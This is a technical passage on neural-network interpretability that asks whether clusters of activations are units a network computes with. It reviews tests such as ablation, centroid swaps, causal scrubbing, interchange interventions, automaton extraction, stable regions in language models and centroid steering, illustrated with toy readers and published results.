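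So removing one direction can greatly affect one task and barely affect another, which is hard to explain as general damage. The result still doesn't show that the model uses the text and image groups as units. Every test question was in text, so group membership could not distinguish one question from another. The model may use differences in position along the line between the groups, or the removal may have moved its activations to unusual values.

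*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both kinds of error in BERT. It calls a removal *complete* if separate probes can no longer find the target property, and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. (Selectivity has a different meaning for control tasks.) The interventions targeted whether the subject was singular or plural in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". On scales from 0 to 1, two removal methods scored about 0.3 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used the same kind of linear probe to change singular to plural, or plural to singular, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

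Canby and colleagues suggest that completeness is low because of a problem with removal itself. A singular subject can be made plural, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so neither BERT nor the probes have learned to handle the resulting activation. The toy example has the same problem, since no input gives a first coordinate of 5. A reader's response to 5 is therefore weak evidence of how it handles the activations in either cluster.

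## Experiments that replace an activation with another from its cluster

Replacing an activation with another from the same cluster changes its exact position but keeps its cluster membership, whereas removing information from it destroys both. If the output stays the same after a replacement, later layers treat the two activations alike, as the first condition of the working definition requires.

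### Why a small change proves little

The simplest substitute is the centroid. In the toy example, the centroids lie at -0.05 and 10.05 along the first coordinate, and using them in place of the four activations has these effects:

| First coordinate | Substitute | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | -0.05 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | -0.05 | 0 | -0.3 | 0 |
| 9.8 | 10.05 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
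| 10.3 | 10.05 | 0 | -0.5 | 0 |

This test doesn't change the output of A or C, so it can't distinguish them. To do that, the researcher has to replace an activation with one from a different cluster. Replacing -0.2 with 10.05 changes A's output from 0 to 1 but still doesn't change C's.

Reader B does not use the division into two groups, but its results could be mistaken for strong support for the clusters. Replacing an activation with another from its cluster changes B's output by at most 0.5, while the two clusters' outputs are about 20 apart. The centroids account for 99.8% of the variance in B's outputs.

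When clusters are tight, replacing an activation with its centroid changes the output of any smooth function only slightly, because k-means chooses centroids that are near their members. Adding clusters makes the result look even better. If the first coordinates were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a researcher could divide the range into 100 clusters, each 0.1 wide. Every activation would then be within 0.05 of its centroid, and B's output would change by at most 0.1.

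A more informative test compares swaps over the same distance. Suppose the low cluster runs from 0 to 4 and the high cluster from 6 to 10. Replacing 0.5 with 3.5 stays within a cluster, while replacing 3.5 with 6.5 crosses between clusters, and both swaps change the activation by 3. Reader A's output changes only for the second swap. Reader B's output changes by 6 for both swaps, and reader C's output doesn't change for either. This comparison needs clusters that are wide relative to the gap between them. If the clusters are narrow and far apart, no swap between real activations within a cluster covers as much distance as a swap across the gap, and the researcher has to rely on a tolerance set in advance.

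Even if a network treats a cluster as a unit, the centroid can be a poor substitute for the cluster's members. The centroid of (10, 0), (0, 10), (-10, 0) and (0, -10) is (0, 0), which is 10 away from each of them. A network might treat the four points alike but respond differently to (0, 0). Replacing an activation with another member of its cluster is therefore usually a safer test than replacing it with the centroid.

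### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also swap real activations in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a general method for testing explanations of a network. The researcher first states what each part of the network computes, which implies that some activations are interchangeable. The researcher then swaps those activations at random and measures how much worse the network performs.

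For example, suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher proposes that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether at least one of them does. Part C and the third number don't matter. Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both 5 and 8 exceed 3, so the researcher can run the network on the first input with part A's activation from the second, and the output should still be right. The researcher can't do the same with part B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not, but can with part D, because both inputs have a number above 3 in one of the first two places. Part C's activation can come from any input. The full procedure makes all the permitted kinds of swap in the same run, working backwards from the output and drawing new random inputs as it goes.

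To test clusters this way, a researcher would hypothesize that a layer passes on only the cluster number, then replace activations with any others from the same cluster.

Chan and colleagues prefer real activations to zeros or averages because they want to test whether an activation carries any further information that matters for the task, not whether the network could work without the activation. Zeros and averages remove normal variation and can give later layers inputs they never normally receive, with unpredictable effects.

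In one test, a small transformer judged whether strings of parentheses were balanced. The researchers proposed that three attention heads supplied the answer, and added claims about how those heads got their information. They scored each account on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. Two partial accounts scored 88% and 84%, and the complete one scored 72%. More specific accounts permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The test of the complete account combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

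Another test concerned *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. A simple account of how they work recovered only 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% when Redwood Research expanded the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and to include some further routes for information.

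The method can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. For example, in the classifier trained on cats with red patches and dogs with blue ones, a swap between two dogs is nearly always a swap between two blue patches too. The method also allows swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values of the proposed variable, so it can't directly test whether nearly equal values are interchangeable. Finally, a false account can score well because swapping activations independently sometimes removes interference that was harming the network.

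Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon that line of research. He still considered the method the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for. He was pessimistic about the explanations themselves, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful one for a network beyond toy size.

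### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions include both swaps that should change the output and swaps that should not. For example, a network might receive four objects and answer "yes" if the left pair and the right pair both match, or if neither does. A researcher might believe that one part of a layer records whether the left pair matches.

| | Left pair | Right pair | Correct answer |
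|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | match | no match | no |
| Input 2 | no match | match | no |
| Input 1 with the left-pair record from input 2 | no match | no match | yes |

The researcher runs the network on input 1 but sets that part of the layer to the value it had on input 2. If the belief is right, the network should answer "yes", even though it answers "no" to both original inputs. Simply disrupting the network is unlikely to produce the predicted answer reliably across many swaps. The share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer is its *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

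If the part's activations form a "match" cluster and a "no match" cluster, the same experiment tests the first two conditions of the working definition. Swaps within a cluster should not change the answer, and swaps between clusters should change it as the table predicts. But researchers can miss a real structure by testing the wrong part of a network, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes.

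### Stand-ins that fail on unfamiliar inputs

The third condition of the working definition, that clusters should work on new inputs, is hard to meet. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) replaced parts of small transformers with simpler stand-ins and tested whether the networks behaved as before.

They began with two-layer networks trained on the same version of the Dyck language as the networks of Sharma and colleagues. In the second layer, each position produces a query, which the network compares with the keys of earlier positions to decide where to attend. Friedman and colleagues collected the keys and queries for 1,000 training strings and simplified the layer in three ways:

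- they ran k-means on the keys and on the queries, and replaced each one with its nearest centroid;
- they kept only the few directions that captured most of the keys and queries, and discarded the rest;
- they left the keys and queries alone but gave all the attention to the best-matching key.

The original networks were perfect on new strings with familiar structures, where a structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their type. They were nearly perfect on unfamiliar structures and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

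With only four of the 32 directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the strings with familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. The version that used centroids also agreed closely with the original on familiar structures and less closely on unfamiliar ones. Someone who had studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

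The errors suggest that the stand-ins kept the difference between odd and even nesting depths but lost some of the finer differences. Depth changes by one with each bracket, so it alternates between odd and even, and this alternation is prominent in the keys and queries. When the simplified networks attended to the wrong bracket, it tended to be an even number of positions away from the right one.

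In a separate analysis with 16 clusters, most query clusters corresponded to particular depths, and the nearest key cluster usually held the same depths, although a few clusters mixed a depth with the one two levels above or below. These clusters suggest that the network matches brackets by depth, but it uses finer differences in depth than they preserve, so they are not its units under the working definition. This result also makes it more plausible that attention uses depth in the similar networks of Sharma and colleagues, where removing depth from the final residual stream had little effect.

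Giving all the attention to one key had the opposite result. This stand-in matched the original well except on deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On these strings, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave other brackets enough to make its answer wrong. The stand-in gave those other brackets no attention, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the original. A poor match also isn't always due to fitting a simplification to training data, because this one used none.

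Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer networks to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time by reducing it to fewer directions, and counted agreement only on characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. In the most extreme case, reducing what seemed to be an induction head to 16 directions lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. However, agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting.

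Clusters did better on SCAN, a task in which a network translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The training data included "jump" only on its own, and the test used it in longer instructions. Both centroids and reduced directions worked about as well on the test as on familiar instructions. Friedman and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that networks which succeed at the test place "jump" close to other verbs. Centroids calculated from the training data would then still fit the activations for "jump". The replacements worked slightly less well on instructions longer than those in training.

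A wider sample of inputs might reduce these gaps by giving clusters to the unfamiliar cases, but it might not be enough. Clustering favours differences that account for a lot of the variation between activations, and a small difference can matter for generalisation. All these networks were small, and the experiments replaced keys and queries rather than the whole residual stream.

### Clusters as the states of a machine

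A *recurrent network* feeds its activation back into itself with each new symbol, so a small difference between activations in the same cluster can grow at every step. Clusters in such a network therefore have to meet a stricter requirement to count as the units it computes with.

Researchers often compare these networks with *finite automata*. An automaton is in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. For example, an automaton that detects three 0s in a row in strings of 0s and 1s needs four states. Three are for strings that end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth is for strings that have already contained three 0s in a row. The strings 10 and 0110 both lead to the state for one 0, so the automaton treats them identically from then on.

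If a recurrent network works like this and its clusters are the states, the current cluster and the next symbol must fix the next cluster. Let $F(h, x)$ be the activation that follows $h$ when the network reads $x$. Then for every symbol $x$,

$$c(h) = c(h') \quad \Rightarrow \quad c(F(h, x)) = c(F(h', x))$$

Members of a cluster must also give the same output. If both conditions hold, swapping one member for another never changes the output, however long the rest of the string is.

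Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a way to extract an automaton from a trained network. They divided the range of each of the network's N neurons into q equal intervals, which cuts activation space into $q^N$ cells. The algorithm feeds in ever longer strings and records which cell leads to which. It uses the first activation to reach a cell in place of any later one that lands there, and so treats activations in the same cell as interchangeable. A standard procedure then merges states of the automaton where doing so doesn't change the result.

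Omlin and Giles trained networks with eight neurons on strings classified by a random ten-state automaton. Different values of q often gave different automata for the same network, several of which classified every training string correctly. The smallest of these usually made the fewest errors on new strings, and it often beat the network itself:

| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network's errors | Smallest automaton's errors | Other automata's errors |
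|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |

This is a good result for someone who wants the automaton and plans to discard the network. It is mixed evidence about the network, for the same reason as the attention replacement that outperformed the original. With 1,000 training strings, the smallest automaton made almost no errors on strings of length 1,000, while the network got about one in 22 wrong, so the automaton did not describe what the network was doing on those strings. Omlin and Giles attributed the network's errors to internal states that become unstable as strings get longer. Small differences between states in the same cell apparently build up until they affect the answer.

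### Kolen's objection and Casey's theorem

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce an automaton even when the network doesn't work like one. In automata theory, two states are usually considered the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and being close together doesn't guarantee that.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number and drops any whole part. The output is A for numbers below 1/3, B for numbers between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above that. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the rule gives

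| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| From 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |
| Outputs | A, A | B, B | A, A | B, B | C, C | B, B | A, A | B, B | C, A |

The two numbers seem interchangeable until step 8. Starting them closer together only delays the split, since the difference doubles at every step. Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three units, which he started from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By step 17, some gave one output and some the other, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region where the network operates. A single swap followed by only a few steps would not have revealed this divergence.

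Kolen also objected that the apparent machine depends on how the observer divides the space. He imagined a point moving around a circle at a steady speed while an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Across many speeds, the records contain runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of nearly equal length. No finite automaton can check this pattern for runs of unlimited length, because it would have to store arbitrarily large numbers. Dividing the circle into three regions produces a pattern that requires a still more powerful kind of machine, even though the point moves in the same way.

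The objection is weaker for networks without feedback, because a fixed number of layers limits the number of steps in which small differences can grow. But even a single layer with a steep threshold can separate two neighbouring activations, as the earlier example of 4.99 and 5.01 showed. Kolen therefore conceded too much in accepting that clustering works for these networks on the ground that each layer preserves neighbourhoods.

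A theorem published a few years later supports extraction for networks whose finite-state computation is robust to small disturbances. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that such a recurrent network must organise its activation space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation, with the states corresponding to separate regions of the space. This is compatible with Kolen's argument, because Kolen's examples are systems that don't perform such a computation. A cluster still may not match a state, since a clustering algorithm may divide one of the regions or join two of them.

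So the answer for a particular network depends on whether it performs a finite-state computation. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) obtained automata that matched their networks' behaviour on all the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of languages that a finite automaton can recognise. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, described recurrent networks that learned languages no finite automaton can process. For example, to predict the end of a string of n a's followed by n b's, a network has to keep track of n. A fixed set of clusters can't do that for every n, so a network that handles such strings must use an activation's position within its cluster.

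### When any algorithm fits any network

Interchange interventions can also go wrong if the researcher has too much freedom in describing the activations. The relevant information may be spread across many neurons, so researchers now often train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites each activation in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between inputs, convert the result back into an activation and run the rest of the network. The map is trained to make the network's outputs match the proposed algorithm's as often as possible.

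Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between almost any network and almost any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. The other three are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

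If every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute any property the algorithm uses. After a swap, the map can convert the new coordinates into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map then does the computation, and the network only has to produce the output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained a small network to near-perfect accuracy on the task with two pairs of objects. Interchange-intervention accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps, which here rotate or reflect the space, but was close to perfect in every layer with more complicated maps. The apparent difference between layers therefore depended on the choice of map. The complicated maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

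They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. Complicated maps matched the algorithm perfectly in untrained models of every size they tested, although these models can't do the task. A linear map came close only for the fully trained model, and its accuracy improved roughly as the model learned the task.

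Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on swaps they had not used to train the maps, so testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. But the theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, and the results with Pythia partly support this. But a network might store information that no linear map can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted maps as part of the claim that a network implements an algorithm. It cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in non-linear "onion" representations, but notes that nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses causally. It also reports a debate in neuroscience over whether linear maps are too restrictive or already too permissive. Sutter and colleagues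 point out that research on probes faced the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy without settling it. They mention control tasks as a partial remedy. Running the same search on a random network is another useful check.

Clusters avoid part of this problem if the researcher finds them using distance alone. K-means doesn't use the network's output, so it can't adjust the groups to make a later swap succeed. That protection disappears if the researcher tries many distance measures and values of k and keeps the combination whose swaps succeed most often. In the extreme case, the groups would be like Azhar's regions, which are defined by the network's answers, and every swap within a group would be guaranteed to succeed.

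## Experiments that move activations between clusters

Swapping one activation for another compares the output at two points, but it doesn't show how the output changes on the way from one to the other. Researchers can find out by *interpolation*, which slides an activation along the straight line between them. If $h_0$ comes from one cluster and $h_1$ from another, the later layers run on

$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_0 + \alpha\,h_1$$

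for values of α from 0 to 1, and the researcher plots the output against α.

### Steps, ramps and flat lines

In the toy example, sliding the first coordinate from 0.1 to 9.8, with the second coordinate fixed, gives these outputs:

| α | First coordinate | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 2.525 | 0 | 5.05 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 4.95 | 0 | 9.9 | unchanged |
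| 0.75 | 7.375 | 1 | 14.75 | unchanged |
| 1 | 9.8 | 1 | 19.6 | unchanged |

As we interpolate an activation from one cluster to another, reader A's output changes abruptly, reader B's changes steadily, and reader C's stays the same. Interpolation therefore distinguishes A from B, which removing information can't do.

A step in the output is evidence that the reader uses the clusters only if the step falls in the gap between them. Suppose another reader outputs 1 when the first coordinate exceeds 10. Sliding from -0.2 to 10.3 also produces a clean step, at an α of about 0.97, but this reader gives different outputs for 9.8 and 10.3, which belong to the same cluster. So the researcher needs to know where each cluster's members lie along the line. Sliding between two members of one cluster also helps, because the output should hardly change if the reader uses the clusters.

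The result also depends on which output the experiment measures. A network's top-ranked next word can't change gradually, so a plot of that word alone will show a step in almost any network, including one that responds to position as smoothly as reader B. A continuous measure taken before the network selects a word is more informative.

### Stable regions in language models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found steps of this kind in two families of open-weight models, Qwen2 and OLMo, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of two prompts, and slid from the first prompt's activation A to the second's, B, using 50 evenly spaced values of α. All other positions kept their activations from the first prompt. The output was the residual stream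 after the last layer, before the model converts it into scores for words:

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

Here F runs the remaining layers on the first prompt. They plotted $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair was flat, jumped sharply, then flattened again. The difference in score between the top predictions for the two prompts followed a similar path, so the jump reflected a change in what the model predicted. Another pair, about opening a dusty book, ended with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", and its curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the activations for "very" and "in" lie in different *stable regions*, while those for "mist" and "dust" probably share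 one. Within a stable region, small changes to the activations hardly affect the output.

The conclusion about "mist" and "dust" doesn't follow from the curve alone. Dividing by $d(1)$ makes every curve end at 1, however much the output changed. A straight line could come from a tiny drift inside a stable region, or from a model that responds to position as reader B does. Only the size of $d(1)$ can distinguish these two cases. Janiak and colleagues also report that the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, "mist" and "dust" might not be interchangeable for those models.

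They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It was close to a straight line in models with random weights and grew steeper during training, with the steepness levelling off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The steps therefore come from training, unlike the structure that also appears in random networks.

A steeper median could mean that more pairs have a boundary between them, or that each boundary is sharper. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues took flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space, each passing through three real activations, and coloured every point by how closely the model's output there matched its outputs at those three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed, solid patches appeared with increasingly sharp borders, and in some slices one region seemed to split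 into two.

Stable regions also seem to be much larger than linear regions, within which the network's gates don't change. A slide between dissimilar prompts typically crossed one stable-region boundary, but in Qwen2-0.5B hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates had a different sign at the end than at the start. This count is a weak lower bound on the number of linear-region boundaries crossed, because it omits all the other layers and any gate that switched and then switched back. Crossing most of these boundaries evidently changes the output very little.

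Stable regions may not be clusters. Like Azhar's regions, they depend on the output and not on how the activations are distributed, so a stable region might contain several clusters or only part of one. The evidence that stable regions follow meaning comes from comparing pairs of prompts, not groups that an algorithm found beforehand. A direct test would cluster the activations by distance alone, then check whether the output changes sharply as an activation moves gradually between clusters and barely changes as it moves within one.

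Where the experiment was done also limits what it can show about meaning. After one layer, attention has moved information between positions only once, so the activation probably still depends heavily on the last token. The regions may therefore largely reflect which word came last. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the slide after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. Gemma was an exception, which matters because several studies of clusters and directions, including the next one, use it.

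Research on *region migration* concerns a different kind of region, the linear region, whose boundaries move away from data points late in training. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) attributes this movement to massive activations, a few hidden-layer values that are far larger than the rest. Setting the four largest to zero in a small GPT model raised the average number of boundaries near an input from about 12 to 43 and reduced the share of predictions that survived a small adversarial disturbance from 59% to 2%. But massive activations are typically the same whatever the input, so they can make a network more stable without sorting its inputs into groups.

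### Regions with a centre and a shape

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from the activations instead of the output. They divide activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own centre and shape, and then test whether moving activations between regions changes what a model writes. Their tool is a *mixture of factor analyzers*, a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes an activation in region k as

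$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions along which its members vary, z gives the position of this activation along those directions, and ε is noise. The model assumes that z and ε follow normal distributions, which makes each region an elongated cloud with covariance

$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

where Ψ holds the noise variance of each coordinate. The density over the whole space adds the clouds together, each with a weight $\pi_k$:

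$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

The probability that x belongs to region k is that region's share of the density at x,

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}$$

Taking shape into account can change which region a point belongs to. Suppose two regions of equal weight have centroids at (0, 0) and (5, 3), and both have variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The point (5, 0) is 5 from the first centroid and 3 from the second, so k-means would assign it to the second. The mixture divides each squared distance by the variance in that direction, which gives 25/10 = 2.5 for the first centroid and 9/1 = 9 for the second. It therefore assigns the point to the first region with a probability of about 96%. This avoids some of the trouble k-means has with long, parallel clusters.

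Shafran and colleagues fitted these mixtures to the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at layers about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each. They initialized the centroids with K-means, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximize the likelihood of 100 million recorded activations.

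Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts, while others were broad, such as one that covered several film genres. Using more regions increased the proportion of narrow ones. Most of Gemma's regions then corresponded to individual tokens, but most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions.

Themes often extended over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model judged that at least one of the three nearest neighbours shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, and that all three did in 20%. Emotions, for example, covered a group of neighbouring regions, with separate ones for happiness and surprise. Later layers might process several of these regions in the same way, or distinguish between activations within one.

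### Transferring a country or a continent

Shafran and colleagues used two tests from a standard benchmark to find out whether the regions carry information that affects the output. One measures whether an intervention can change a particular attribute of an entity, such as its continent, country or language. The other targets the model's record of which position holds the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. For these tests they fitted smaller mixtures, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's training data.

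They combined the mixture with *desiderata-based masking*, which uses labelled examples to learn which parts of an activation to swap. For comparison, they used published scores for masking without the mixture and for *distributed alignment search*, which trains a linear map to make the swaps succeed.

| Model | Information swapped | Mixture | Masking | Alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 85.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% |
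| Gemma | Language | 64.0% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Country | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma | Answer position | 80.2% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama | Continent | 81.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama | Language | 67.3% | 63.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama | Country | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama | Answer position | 70.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

The mixture beat masking, a strong baseline, on five of the eight tasks. All five wins involve continents, languages or countries. Shafran and colleagues also replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and no clusters, and it scored the same as the mixture on these attributes. The wins therefore support the factor analyzer's way of describing variation, but not the division into clusters.

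When Shafran and colleagues swapped only the centroids in Gemma for the same attributes, accuracy stayed at 86% for continents, 64% for languages and 59% for countries. Region membership was enough to achieve the mixture's full score, but it may simply be a coarse record of position along a few directions, since a model without regions did equally well.

The regions did matter for answer position, since a single factor analyzer scored only about 35% in both models, far below the mixture. But Gemma's accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when the swaps used only centroids, so positions within the regions evidently carried much of the information the swaps needed. This result is closer to Shea's modest version of the cluster view, in which an activation's exact position still matters, than to his radical version, in which only membership matters.

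### Steering towards a centroid

Shafran and colleagues also used the centroids for *steering*, which changes a model's output by pushing its activations towards a chosen point or along a chosen direction. They replaced the activation x at the last position with

$$(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu$$

so that α = 0 leaves it unchanged and α = 1 puts it exactly on the centroid. For example, if x is (2, 0) and μ is (10, 4), an α of 0.5 gives (6, 2). Steering with a sparse autoencoder usually works differently, by adding a multiple of one direction to x wherever x happens to be.

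The researchers had the models continue the phrase "I think that" while steering them towards one of 250 randomly chosen centroids or along one of 250 autoencoder directions. For each centroid or direction, they tried 15 strengths and generated eight continuations at each. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a description of the intended concept, and on the same scale for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the strength that worked best. The harmonic mean is low if either rating is low.

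In Gemma, the median score for centroids was roughly twice that for autoencoder directions. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although layer 8 was an exception. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve results. Centroids scored higher because the text they produced matched the concept better, although it was slightly less fluent on average. Both a simple instruction in the prompt and a method trained on labelled examples did better than centroids or autoencoder directions.

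The scores were low. In a preliminary test at one layer of Gemma, centroids averaged 0.24 and autoencoder directions 0.195. The comparison also depends on the descriptions, which came from different sources. An accurate direction with a poor description would score badly because the text would not match the description.

Adding the centroid to the activation, instead of moving the activation towards it, cut the average from 0.24 to 0.124 in the same preliminary test. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that centroids mainly encode absolute positions. Another possible reason is that a centroid includes whatever all activations have in common. Adding this shared part again would lengthen the activation without making it more typical of the target region.

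These results are encouraging for someone who wants to control a model, because the centroids come from unlabelled data and moving activations towards one can make the model write about the corresponding theme. But this can work even if the network doesn't use clusters. Reader B has no threshold, yet moving its first coordinate from 0.1 halfway to the high centroid at 10.05 raises its output from 0.2 to 10.15, and moving it all the way raises the output to 20.1. An evaluator looking for high outputs would count this as a success.

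The activation at the last position also contains much of what the model will use to choose its next word. Replacing most of it with an average from texts about films should favour words about films, whether or not the model has a unit for films. Plotting the output at every strength that Shafran and colleagues tried, rather than reporting only the best one, could help to show whether it does. If the model uses the region as a unit, its output should change abruptly when the activation crosses the region's border, then change little as the activation moves further inside.

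### Activating a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can happen when researchers swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, a swap of this kind changes the activation $h$ to

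$$h' = h + (h_{\text{source}} \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

In one of their examples, a network turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then computes its output from the three coordinates as

$$y = -2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is always x. The network ignores the first coordinate, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so all the information reaches the output through the third.

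Now let v be $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third coordinate entirely. Swapping along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 adds (2, -2, 0) to the activation:

| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap along v | 3 | -2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1 with only the first coordinate from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
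| Input 1 with only the second coordinate from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the inputs comes from the first coordinate, and the swap along v converts part of it into a value of the second coordinate that never normally occurs. The output is still exactly what a researcher would expect if the network stored x along v. If inputs near 1 and inputs near 5 formed two clusters, moving activations between them along v would therefore appear to confirm that the network reads the clusters from this direction.

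Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, which the model should complete with the name that has appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that would reverse the model's preference between the two names. The scores below show how much each swap reduced the preference for the correct name. A score of 0% means no effect, and a score above 100% means the model usually came to prefer the other name.

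| What the swap changed | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Direction found in one MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% |
| The whole activation of that MLP layer | -8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

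The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without the part that the next weights ignore, and swapping the layer's whole activation didn't reproduce the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. A search based on an MLP layer with random weights produced an even stronger illusory direction, so the effect doesn't require learned computation in that layer.

They obtained a similar result in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of landmarks. Swapping along the directions they found often changed the model's answer, but swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They argued informally that such directions should be common wherever an unused MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommended searching for directions in the residual stream, which later layers can't bypass, and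 checking any result against more than the model's final output.

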